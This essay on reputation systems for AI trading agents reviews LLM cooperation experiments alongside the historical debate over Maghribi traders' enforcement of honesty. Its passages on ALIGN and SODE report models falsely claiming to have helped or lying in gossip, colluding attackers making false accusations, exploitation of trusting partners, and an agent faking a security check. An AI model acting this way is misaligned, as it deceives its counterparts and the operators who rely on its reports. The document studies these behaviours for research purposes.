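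With no mechanism, competition lowered the score from 0.07 to 0.02, and cooperative models such as GPT-4o died out. When models played the same partner repeatedly, competition raised the score from 0.59 to 0.99, because models that cooperated with one another earned more than those that cheated and were then cheated in return. The score reached about 1.00 with either mediators or contracts.

These results leave out reputation. The calculation requires each model's payoff against every other model, which is easy to measure when partners are fixed. Under reputation, a player's score depends on everyone it meets and on what happened when those partners met others. A change in the market shares would alter all the scores, so researchers would have to rerun the games for each new mix. CoopEval therefore does not show whether competition would improve the results under reputation as it did under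 repeated play.

The scores from the public goods game give a small reason for doubt. When players could see their partners' records, Qwen3-30B earned 1.22 points per round and GPT-4o earned 1.13, while the two Gemini models earned about 1.01 each. With the longer chain, the reasoning version of Gemini dropped to 0.95. A player that never contributes earns at least 1, so Gemini was contributing to pools from which others took more than it did. Operators who copied the highest earners would have moved away from Gemini, at least at first. But early rankings can reverse. Under contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second-highest earner in the same game and finished second from last after the mix of players changed.

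### An earlier experiment with reputation and selection

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had already combined reputation with a form of selection, testing one model at a time. Twelve agents running the same model each began with 10 units and played 12 rounds of a donation game. In each round, the donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received double that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles, and no pair met twice. The donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and the same information one step further back.

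After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. This process continued for ten generations and selected among written strategies, not among models.

Vallinder and Hughes got very different results from the three models they tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's donations grew over the generations, GPT-4o's shrank in all five runs, and several runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash improved and then collapsed. In one sample of the strategies, Claude's opening donation rose from 40% in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%.

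Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. The average donation in the first generation was between 50% and 54% in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population below some threshold ends up in mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but one would fit the theory, since universal refusal is also always an equilibrium.

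Donors could also punish recipients by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option helped Claude, which punished in 0.06% of encounters, but hurt Gemini, which punished in 14% of them and destroyed much of what its agents had.

When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and disappeared among Gemini agents. The longer history therefore mattered, the reverse of what Tewolde and colleagues found with newer models and a much larger log. But Vallinder and Hughes point out that a donor can also learn from a longer history how generous the population is in general. They also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations might have risen simply because Claude tends to revise advice in a generous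 direction, even if agents hardly punished stingy recipients. Vallinder and Hughes did not run the experiment that would separate this effect from the effect of the records.

Zhu and colleagues later objected that cooperation was not an equilibrium because the game had a finite length. This objection is too strong. The game ended after round 12, but the prompts never gave that number, and an agent that doesn't know which round is the last can't reason backwards from it. One of the evolved Claude strategies did call for larger donations in the final 14% of rounds, but the agent couldn't tell when those rounds began. However, the prompts also didn't state the probability of another round, so there is no δ for calculating whether cooperation was in the agents' interest.

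Every agent in a run also used the same model, whereas traders in an open market would use different ones. Claude's success among copies of itself is therefore weak evidence of how it would do among agents like GPT-4o.

### Reading a record and protecting one's own

An agent may treat others according to their records without looking after its own record. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured these two habits separately in five small open models. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo-3-7B-Think), and two were instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B), which developers train to follow requests without long reasoning.

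Each model played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers. The prompt included the stranger's recent moves and a score from −5 to +5. In half of the trials, the model was also told that its own move would go on public record for future opponents to see. In the other half, it was told that it would remain anonymous.

| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
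| Extra cooperation with high-scoring strangers, compared with low-scoring ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the model's own move is public | 12 points | 4 points |

*Differences in the rate of cooperation, in percentage points.*

The stranger's record clearly influenced both groups' choices. The effect on their own records influenced them much less, although reputation works as a sanction only if agents act to protect their own records. The reasoning models did better on both measures. When their choices were private, they sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect +5 than against those with +4, as if a very trusting partner were a better target for exploitation.

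The test probably understates how much the models would protect a reputation that benefited them. Each trial was a single round, so the promised future opponents never appeared, and a model playing for points had no reason to build up its reputation score. A fairer test would let the model benefit later from a good reputation.

Jung and colleagues also report that when models had no information about the stranger, the reasoning models cooperated in 60% of trials and the instruction-tuned models in 20%. This would contradict the idea that reasoning makes models selfish, but the test set contained only ten such trials, too few to be conclusive.

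In another experiment by Jung and colleagues, models played 30 rounds against programmed opponents, some generous and others extortionate. Qwen3-8B cooperated with the generous ones 53 points more often. The difference rose to 80 points when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. The same sentence had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which continued to cooperate slightly more with the extortionate opponents. They report this effect for repeat partners, not for the reputation trials, but it suggests that an operator might be able to make some agents more responsive to lost future business just by adding a sentence to the prompt.

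Small open models may behave differently from the agents that firms will trust with money, and even the strongest models in CoopEval date from 2025. More recent work includes *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which compares reasoning and non-reasoning models, and *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which considers reputation as one influence on favouritism.

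### Language models as judges of conduct

Someone also has to decide what goes on the record, and a marketplace could have a language model do this by reading about each transaction and rating the parties. The model's assessment rule would then determine which agents lose their good reputations.

Pires and colleagues tested which rules models apply by giving 21 of them a set of 43,200 short scenarios. In each, a donor helps a recipient or refuses to, and the prompt states whether the recipient has a good or bad reputation. The model then rates the donor as good or bad. When the recipient had a good reputation, every model except Llama 2 7B rated donors as good for helping and bad for refusing.

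The models disagreed about recipients with a bad reputation. Most approved of helping them but differed on whether refusing them was acceptable, which put these models between image scoring and simple standing, which accepts such refusals. Newer and larger versions generally leaned further towards simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B often condemned both donors who had helped a bad recipient and those who had refused, a mixture of image scoring and shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule.

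These differences would matter to a marketplace that replaced the model it uses as a judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the same developer but apply quite different rules, so an upgrade could turn a justified refusal into an offence, or the reverse, without any announcement. Nearly all the models also changed their verdicts when the names in a scenario implied a different gender or cultural background, and the setting had a larger effect. Software agents may have no gender, but descriptions of their disputes will still vary in ways that could affect the verdict.

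Instructions can change the rule a model uses to judge other agents, though not always in the desired direction. Pires and colleagues told some of the models that their verdicts could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All of those models moved towards image scoring, which gives an agent a bad reputation for refusing to cooperate with a cheat. That rule works better than stricter ones when opinions are private, so the instruction would suit a market without a common register better than a market with one.

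Judges of this kind, which lean towards image scoring, would also mark down the players in CoopEval for nearly always defecting against a partner that had just defected. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so this is a possible conflict that still needs to be tested.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newer models that Wei and colleagues tested as judges, had the same weakness. Each model judged every combination of move and reputations in the three-player public goods game 50 times. When given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models approved of nearly all contributions and disapproved of nearly all refusals.

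Wei and colleagues then tried two prompts to help the models. One summarised what the leading eight rules have in common, and the other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation while resisting free riders, and that refusing can be acceptable. Both made the models more willing to approve of refusals, mainly when the other two players were both in bad standing. When only one of them was, the models approved of a refusal by a player in good standing in a minority of runs. Wei and colleagues call these models "overly forgiving" because they mostly ignore the "one bad, halt" half of the principle behind the most robust rules.

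## Exclusion from trade: the case of the Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders of the eleventh century may have kept one another honest across the Mediterranean by refusing to deal with cheats, with little help from courts. Many of the language-model judges were reluctant to approve this kind of refusal.

Exclusion is a stronger threat to a cheat than losing one partner. If only the partner he cheated leaves, he can look for a replacement. Under exclusion, people he never harmed also refuse to trade with him, so a replacement is hard to find. How strong the threat is depends on how many people refuse and how badly he needs their trade.

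### Goods in someone else's hands

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim West (North Africa west of Egypt, and Muslim Sicily and Spain). A merchant in Fustat, or Old Cairo, could sail to Palermo with his goods or ship them to a trader there who acted as his overseas agent. Shipping saved him the cost and danger of the voyage. But the overseas agent unloaded the cargo, paid the customs and the bribes, stored the goods, and decided when to sell them, to whom and at what price. He could also keep the goods for himself, or report a lower price than he had received and pocket the difference. The merchant was in much the same position as the buyer who pays in advance for a security check.

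Historians know about this trade mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat where people left discarded writings that might contain the name of God. Many business letters ended up there too. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents by or about eleventh-century Jewish traders, most of them letters.

The economic historian Avner Greif used these papers to argue that the traders had solved the problem themselves, through what he calls a coalition (*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, 1993). Members hired only other members as overseas agents, and no member would hire an agent who had cheated any member. If a merchant had himself cheated, overseas agents could cheat him without damaging their reputations.

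### The wage that keeps an overseas agent honest

Greif models how much a merchant must pay to make honesty the better choice. *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord 2006) restates the model in simpler notation. In each period, an honest overseas agent earns a wage W, while one who cheats takes α and his merchant fires him. An honest agent can also lose his post, with probability τ, because trade routes shift or merchants go bankrupt. In each period out of work, he finds a new post with probability h, while a known cheat finds one with probability k. To keep the algebra short, suppose that nobody earns anything between posts.

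Let V be the value of a post to an honest man, counting everything he will earn later. If he loses the post but keeps his good name, his prospects are worth a fraction H of V, because he may have to wait for the next one:

H = h / (1 − δ(1 − h))

The post itself is worth this period's wage plus what follows, whether he keeps his place or loses it:

V = W + δ(1 − τ)V + δτHV

A cheat takes α now. If another merchant hires him, he can steal again, so his prospects are worth α/(1 − δK), where K is the same fraction as H with k in place of h. Honesty pays when V is at least as large, which gives the lowest wage that works:

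W* = α × [1 − δ(1 − τ) − δτH] / (1 − δK)

An honest agent's chance of finding a new job appears in the numerator and lowers the wage, because a good reputation is worth more when it leads to work. A cheat's chance appears in the denominator and raises the wage. If every merchant refuses to hire known cheats, k and K are zero and the formula becomes the one Harbord gives.

Suppose an overseas agent could steal 100 dinars, δ is 0.9, one post in ten ends each period, and an honest agent without a post has a 50% chance of finding one each period. Then H is about 0.91, and the numerator is about 1 − 0.81 − 0.082 = 0.108. If the goods bring the merchant 120 dinars before he pays the wage, and he would make 90 without an agent, he will pay at most 30.

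| A known cheat's chance of a new post in each period | Lowest wage that keeps an overseas agent honest (dinars) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 20.6 |
| 1 in 5 | 30.3 |
| 1 in 2, the same as an honest man's | 59.5 |

In the last row, only the cheated merchant reacts. To keep an agent honest, he would have to pay 59.5 dinars, nearly twice the 30 he can afford, so he sails himself or stays at home. A full boycott lowers the required wage to 10.8 dinars. Trade can continue even if some merchants still hire cheats, because the required wage stays below 30 dinars until a cheat's chance of finding work reaches a little under one in five.

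### Why a merchant would turn down a bargain

Suppose a known cheat offers to work for 8 dinars, which would save the merchant almost 3. Why should the merchant refuse to hire him, when the man robbed somebody else?

In Greif's model, the cheat would steal the merchant's goods at a wage of 8 dinars. Other merchants won't hire him if he loses this post, so he gains less from behaving well than an honest agent does. Setting h to zero in the formula gives the wage that would keep him honest, 19 dinars. At that wage the merchant clears 101, compared with 109.2 from an honest agent at 10.8. The merchant therefore refuses to hire the cheat out of self-interest. Nobody has to punish merchants who break the boycott, so the second-order free riding that undermines image scoring doesn't arise.

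In Greif's model, a cheat is as honest by nature as anyone else, and hiring him is risky only because merchants expect one another to refuse him, which leaves him less to lose by cheating again. If they all expected one another to hire him, he would have as much to lose as anybody, and there would be no reason to turn him away. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. Greif attributes the Maghribis' refusal to hire cheats to shared "collectivist" beliefs, and contrasts them with the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who expected only the victim and those close to him to react.

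Harbord found the argument fragile in several ways. If posts never end by accident (τ = 0), an honest man never needs his good name to find a second post, and both wages in the example come to 10 dinars. Merchants would then be indifferent about joining the boycott. The argument also requires enough honest men looking for work, and trade collapses once too many men have a bad name.

More seriously, the arrangement works only if the cheated merchant wants to fire his own agent. Harbord shows that he will do so only if changing agents costs him nothing or if every merchant can see what every overseas agent does. Neither was true of the Maghribis. A merchant who keeps a cheating agent to avoid the trouble of replacing him invites more cheating, and the arrangement breaks down.

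Harbord's solution is for the cheat to pay his victim at least what he gained. He then keeps his post, and merchants exclude him only if he won't pay. This is also less wasteful when merchants make mistakes, since a wrongly accused man loses some money rather than his living. But it gives merchants a reason to invent accusations. Harbord suggests that the coalition's odd rule about cheating a cheat may have discouraged them from doing so.

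The word "wage" fits poorly because about three-quarters of the Maghribis' agency relations were "formal friendships", in which traders looked after each other's goods without pay. Greif has suggested that the premium for honesty came as better service. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, objects that better service would also have increased what the friend owed in return. Harbord uses a separate model for these friendships, in which every trader is both merchant and overseas agent, and unpaid service follows naturally. Other people also held such a trader's goods and owed him money, and they could withhold both if he cheated. By Greif's count, 71% of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly in the letters worked in both roles, compared with 21% of traders in mid-twelfth-century Genoa.

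### What the letters show

All this shows that a boycott could have worked. Whether one existed has to be judged from the letters, where the main direct evidence is five disputes.

In the best-known case, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote to a correspondent in Alexandria in 1055 to complain about how people treated him. When he greeted them, they told him that he owed money to the authorities. Whatever the topic of conversation, somebody would mention the money he had taken from a Maghribi gentleman. Greif took the letter as evidence that merchants as far away as Sicily had stopped dealing with Abūn when he was accused of embezzlement, and that they resumed after he paid compensation.

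Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, print a long translation of the letter and find much less in it. The letter doesn't identify the gentleman as a trader, and it mentions inheritances and something said in "the court of the Head". The only person who had stopped writing back was a merchant in Fustat, Naharay ben Nissim, and within four years Abūn was doing business with him again. None of Abūn's seven surviving letters mentions compensation. This is a problem for Harbord too, who takes the practice from Greif's account.

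In his reply, *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012), Greif points out that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which meant any hall where people gathered. He adds a second letter in which Abūn says that nobody in those lands will go into partnership with him. His evidence for Sicily, however, is only an inference that the man in Alexandria must have told his relatives in Palermo. People whom Abūn hadn't harmed clearly did turn against him, but the letters don't establish how many or for how long.

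A dispute from around 1040 seems to me better evidence for Greif. Yaʿqūb, a merchant in Fustat, accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā in Tunisia of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale. After going to the Jewish court several times without result, Yaʿqūb threatened to tell Jewish communities everywhere what Yaḥyā had done. Yaḥyā wrote that people had become hostile and that his debtors were withholding payment. Greif's critics reply that the debts belonged to the estate of Yaḥyā's father and that the hostility followed a power of attorney on another matter. Greif answers that Yaḥyā was liable for his father's debts and that both documents concern the quarrel with Yaʿqūb. If he is right, third parties withheld money from Yaḥyā over a sale in which they had no part, after the court had failed to settle the dispute.

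Both sides cite the same letter as evidence. Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo sold his partner's pepper at a low price, later got a better price for his own, and shared the gain although he intended to end the partnership. Greif infers that Khallūf was protecting his reputation with other traders, since he had little more to gain from this partner. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to part on good terms. They also quote his remark that he would never have entered the partnership if he had listened to what people were saying. So bad reports about the partner had been circulating, and Khallūf had ignored them.

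### Courts and outsiders

Edwards and Ogilvie argued in 2008 that the traders relied heavily on the law, recording partnerships in deeds, having courts certify their accounts and correspondence, and sometimes taking debts to Muslim authorities, who could send soldiers to collect. The version published in 2012, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, is more moderate. In it, they accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, but they still deny that any exclusive coalition existed.

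Greif argues that courts did little to make overseas agents honest; he never claimed that the Maghribis avoided courts. In the references his critics cite, he counts at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over agency, all in Jewish courts. In the wider collection, he finds no more than six court documents that could concern such disputes, compared with 13 cases about the estates of agents who died abroad. Yet agency disputes had far more opportunities to arise, since a trader might enter dozens of agency relations in his life.

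Greif's critics answer that the Geniza is a biased sample, because people deposited papers written in Hebrew characters there, while Muslim courts wrote in Arabic. He points to the many Arabic legal papers that survived there anyway, and to merchants' letters, which cover all sorts of business but hardly ever a suit against an overseas agent.

The number of lawsuits can't settle this, as Greif himself says, because few cases would survive from either a court that everyone feared or one that nobody used. The courts' limited powers are more informative. The Jewish court, which in business matters was largely a merchants' court, had no means of its own to make a man stand trial or to check a report from overseas. It awarded no damages and no interest for late payment. In a case from 1085, a merchant in Alexandria had waited about ten years for accounts from a former partner and sued only after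 hearing that the man was in Fustat.

The evidence that courts were weak is therefore fairly good, and better than the evidence that a boycott kept traders honest instead. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that many of these friendships lasted for decades. A trader might have stayed honest just to keep one valuable partner, which is direct reciprocity and needs no coalition.

Greif and his critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, also disagree about how often the Maghribi traders hired outsiders. If the traders hired only members, few of their agents should have been Muslim, but Edwards and Ogilvie list a number of Muslim agents. Greif finds that the list comes to between six and ten different people, in documents that name at least 550 partners and agents, or less than 2%. This calculation could understate the share because it counts only the Muslims his critics cited, but his own sample also gave 2%.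 In Genoa, by comparison, people from elsewhere sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. Greif's theory allows for exceptions, since a merchant could still use an outsider if the profit was high enough to cover the extra risk.

### A network without a boundary

Bernstein still explains the Maghribi trade by private ordering, but without a coalition. She accepts much of what the historians say, including Jessica Goldberg's finding that there is no evidence the Geniza merchants "ever excluded a full-fledged merchant, or had the power to do so". Using about 200 letters available in English, she describes a small-world network, in which traders in each port had dense ties with one another and a smaller number of ties linked the ports. Any two traders were therefore only a few steps apart.

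In such a network, merchants hear the news in their own port and can pass it to other ports fairly easily. A merchant in Palermo doesn't have to follow every trader's conduct in Egypt if he can write to somebody who hears the gossip there. Each merchant makes his own enquiries and avoids people with a bad name, without anyone deciding who is a member or announcing a boycott. A trader who fears being avoided may behave well.

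Bernstein also thinks this account fits the paperwork, which the historians had taken as a sign that the traders relied on law. But her argument is about what the network made possible. Traders could have passed warnings through their ties, and by Goldberg's measure around 15% of the letters' content is about other people's conduct, but we can't tell from either fact how often a warning led to someone losing a post. The translated letters are also only a fraction of those that survive, so the map may be missing some ties.

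The gap between Bernstein and Greif may be smaller than it appears. Greif told her that a complete boycott wasn't necessary, and in his 2012 reply he requires only that merchants could learn about an overseas agent before hiring him. The worked example supports this, since merchants can still afford to keep agents honest when cheats find work in almost one period out of five. Nobody has been able to measure how far the chance of finding work actually fell for a trader like Abūn. Without that figure, the letters can't show whether fear of exclusion kept overseas agents honest or only added to the fear of losing one good friend.

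### What exclusion requires of AI agents

On any of these readings, exclusion works only if others can recognise each member, news of a theft reaches them before the next deal, members have a lasting stake in the trade, and a thief would lose more by leaving it than the theft brings in.

News of cheating can travel much faster among AI agents than it did among the Maghribi traders. Edwards and Ogilvie estimate that word of a cheat could take many months, or even years, to reach every Maghribi trader, and they mention two brothers in Algeria who wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a year after his death. An agent can look up a stranger's record in a public register before it sends six cents. But the Maghribis often protested in their letters that somebody had slandered them, and faster communication would spread slander just as well as accurate reports. If the register ordered compensation,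 buyers' agents would also have the motive Harbord describes for making false complaints.

In one respect, AI agents might be readier than merchants to join a boycott. In Greif's account, a merchant who has cheated is no more dishonest by nature than any other, so the boycott depends entirely on what merchants expect of each other. An agent that has faked a security check may well do it again because its configuration hasn't changed, so a buyer has reason to avoid it whatever other buyers do. This reason disappears if the operator repairs the agent, but a buyer can't easily tell whether it has been repaired.

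Recognising members was easier for the Maghribis than it is for AI agents, which may offer only a wallet address with no declared owner. The Maghribis knew one another by family names, birthplaces and the towns where their relatives lived. When Abūn was in trouble, he added "al-Qabisi" to his signature to remind his correspondent which North African city he came from.

The Maghribis' stake in the trade was also unusually large. Yaḥyā's neighbours could hurt him because they were holding his money. Ling and colleagues found that x402 payments form separate star-shaped clusters. Customers there seldom hold anything that belongs to the sellers, and there are few links comparable to those between ports on which Bernstein's account depends. A deposit could replace the missing stake, and software can hold one more dependably than a trader's debtors could.

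Agents that trade with strangers need exclusion more than the Maghribis did. If every relationship ends after one order, τ is 1. With the other numbers unchanged, a full boycott then keeps a seller honest as long as an honest order earns at least 18% of what the seller could steal. For the six-cent security check, the share is 67%, because honest work earns four cents and cheating earns six. That would be enough even if known cheats found a buyer in nearly three rounds out of ten, compared with five for honest sellers. But if cheats find buyers as easily as honest sellers do, the required share rises to 100%, so sellers stay honest only if honest work earns at least as much as theft.

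How much a cheater loses by leaving is therefore decisive. A Maghribi who cheated and fled gave up his associates and perhaps his family, but some men did it anyway. One trader, Abraham ben Saadya, sent his brother to Fustat with a large quantity of goods, and the brother became the pupil of an alchemist. Greif observes that the brother saw his future in alchemy and not in trade, so the merchants' good opinion was of little use to him. An AI agent's operator can cheat without having to change profession, because it can open another wallet and return to the same market under a new name. If buyers treat newcomers as well as sellers with a clean record, the operator is as likely to find its next buyer as an honest seller is.

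## Gossip and ostracism among language-model agents

A Maghribi merchant could learn of a theft in another port from a letter sent by someone there. AI agents that share no central register would depend on similar reports. Gossip here means a witness's report to others who did not see what happened. It can be favourable or hostile, so a buyer who posts that a seller's security check was thorough is also gossiping.

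Without gossip, only the buyer and seller know about a faked check, so the next buyer can't react to it. Gossip spreads the news, but other agents receive only a claim and have to decide whether to believe it.

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, place gossip between private opinion and public ratings. The agents in their model are programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. Each forms opinions from what it sees, then averages them with the opinions of all agents within a certain distance. If that distance is zero, agents rely on their own experience, and if it is unlimited, they all share one score, much as on a marketplace with central ratings. But averaging can spread a mistake. Suppose one agent in a group of four wrongly scores an honest seller at −1, while the other three know nothing about the seller and score it at 0. After averaging, all four wrongly score the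 seller at −0.25.

### When only the recipient sees what happened

Zhu and colleagues tested gossip among language models with a system called ALIGN. In each round of a donation game, a donor decides whether to give up 1 so that the recipient gains 5. Only the recipient sees the decision. The recipient then chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes a short message about the donor. The message goes into a permanent log that every later donor can read before deciding.

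The prompts described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They pointed out that the recipient's message might affect how others treated the donor later, but didn't tell agents to cooperate. In the main version, they also advised agents to check whether departing from their strategy once would benefit them.

Nine copies of the same model played together, and the researchers ran each condition with five random seeds. In the endless version, they told the agents in the prompts that rounds would continue indefinitely, but play stopped after 36 rounds, when every pair had met once. Each agent therefore donated only four times.

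The table shows how often donors helped. With these payoffs, c/b is 0.2, so a self-interested donor has a reason to help only in the last two columns.

| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
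| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Without gossip, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never helped. With gossip and δ = 0.99, cooperation ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 across the eight models.

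That increase doesn't prove that donors helped because they feared losing help later. With gossip, GPT-4o mini helped almost every time, even when the game had a known end or δ was too low to make helping worthwhile. It seems to respond to talk of reputation whether or not a reputation has any value. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini provide much better evidence, because they helped only when future rounds mattered enough, even though both had gossip in all four of the right-hand columns.

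Some of the other results depend heavily on the prompts. When Zhu and colleagues removed the advice about one-off departures, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation at δ = 0.99 rose from 0.60 to 0.91, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 0.94 to 0.58. Removing a step in which agents reflected on their past experience reduced cooperation to zero for Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B.

### False reports

Nobody checks the messages in ALIGN, and some were false. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. In another, Qwen3-235B accused a donor of defecting when the donor had just helped it, and urged all future agents to withhold help. Neither message served an obvious purpose.

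Zhu and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks. They first added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The other agents helped it less and less as it met more of them and complaints about it accumulated. The researchers then added two agents that refused to help anyone, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers.

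No pair met twice, so a regular agent could not check an accusation by dealing with the accused again. But it knew what it had done itself, so if an attacker accused it falsely, it had a reason to doubt that attacker's other messages. ALIGN's rules also limited the attack. Only the recipient can report on a donor, so an accomplice can praise an attacker only once, while every other recipient can truthfully report a refusal. In an open market, two colluding agents could trade with each other repeatedly and produce far more praise.

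Letting donors report on themselves did more damage. The recipient still wrote its own message, so a refusal could produce two contradictory accounts. DeepSeek's reasoning version and o4-mini kept helping, and at least 97% of their reports were true. But cooperation fell from 0.69 to zero with Qwen3-235B, from 0.73 to 0.22 with Kimi K2, and from 0.94 to 0.15 with Llama 4 Maverick. Llama's reports were true 15% of the time, the same as its rate of helping, which suggests it claimed to have helped nearly every time it refused. In the first round of one run, Qwen3-235B reasoned that nobody had a track record yet, so later agents wouldn't know which account to believe.

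Zhu and colleagues present this test as further evidence that ALIGN is robust, which is fair for the other five models but not for these three. Their weakness is serious for a market, because sellers describe their own work all the time.

### Reviews in a small market

Another test by Zhu and colleagues is closer to the six-cent security check. Six sellers traded with six buyers. A seller chose either high quality, which cost it 1, or low quality, which cost nothing. A buyer chose a customised product for 3, a standard product for 1, or no purchase, and then reviewed the seller publicly. The table gives the seller's gain first.

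| | Buyer orders customised | Buyer orders standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller earns 1 more by supplying low quality, whatever the buyer orders. The buyer does better with the customised product only if the quality is high, so ordering it shows trust in the seller.

With the reasoning version of DeepSeek, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised orders from 8% to 95%. Sellers' average gain per round rose from 1.06 to 1.91, and buyers' from 1.06 to 2.93. GPT-4o mini, which had helped reliably in the donation game, supplied high-quality products only 13% of the time even with reviews.

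Kimi K2's sellers also delivered high quality 99% of the time, up from 26%. However, its buyers ordered the customised product only 38% of the time, and its sellers' average gain fell from 1.05 to 0.76. The sellers had earned good reviews, but too few buyers acted on them. An operator whose earnings fell like this might well go back to low quality.

### Choosing partners

An ALIGN agent in the donation game can refuse to help a cheat, but it can't choose whom it meets. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave agents that choice in RepuNet, the system they describe in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). Each RepuNet agent keeps a short description and a score from −1 to 1 for itself and for the agents it knows about. It also decides which agents to stay linked to as possible future partners.

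Gossip in RepuNet is private. After a meeting, an agent decides whether to gossip about its partner and, if so, picks a listener. The listener rates the report's credibility on a five-point scale, based on the gossiper's reputation and the amount of earlier gossip the listener found hard to believe. The listener may then lower the score of the agent being discussed and cut its own link to that agent.

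Ren and colleagues ran 20 GPT-4o mini agents five times in each of three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary scheme to save electricity. In the third, an investor handed money to a trustee, who had promised to share the proceeds but could break the promise. The table gives the cooperation rates at the end of the runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
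|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reputations but no gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

RepuNet worked, but gossip contributed little, since removing it lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points. Without gossip, agents judged partners by their own experience and could leave the bad ones, which is direct reciprocity with a free choice of partner. Gossip also seldom served as a warning, and in the electricity scheme about 90% of it was positive.

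Ren and colleagues also report that RepuNet isolated exploiters. In their network diagrams, agents with high scores form dense clusters, while those with low scores have few or no links. The diagrams come from one of five runs, so they show that isolation can happen but not how regularly.

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on altruists. The prompts described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic or public-spirited and the other ten as self-interested. Altruists may make the first cooperative moves that get a population out of universal refusal. But altruism doesn't explain the whole result, because the same mix of agents cooperated in only 9% of cases in the prisoner's dilemma without RepuNet. With RepuNet the rate was 93%, so if all agents played equally often, the self-interested ones cooperated at least 86% of the time.

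The choice of model is probably a bigger problem. In ALIGN, GPT-4o mini helped even when it had nothing to gain, so its behaviour in RepuNet is weak evidence of what deters a self-interested trader. However, Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet, compared with 10% and 25% without it.

### Why gossip did better than bare records

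Records of past moves were much less effective at getting models to cooperate in CoopEval than gossip was in ALIGN. The fairest comparison is with a second ALIGN game, a prisoner's dilemma in which both players decide at once and then gossip about each other. With gossip, the eight models cooperated 65% of the time on average, although individual models ranged from 17% to 100%. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, models that saw their partners' records cooperated 41% of the time on average.

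Gossip should not get credit for the whole difference. Zhu and colleagues compared gossip with no information, not with a plain list of moves. Their payoffs also favoured cooperation more, since the partner gained five times what the cooperator gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval.

Each ALIGN group also consisted of copies of one model, apart from any attackers, whereas CoopEval mixed six models that behave differently. Copies are likely to interpret a message the same way and expect the same response to it, which makes it easier to settle on a common rule. This explanation is plausible but still conjecture. Testing it would take an experiment that changed only the mix of models.

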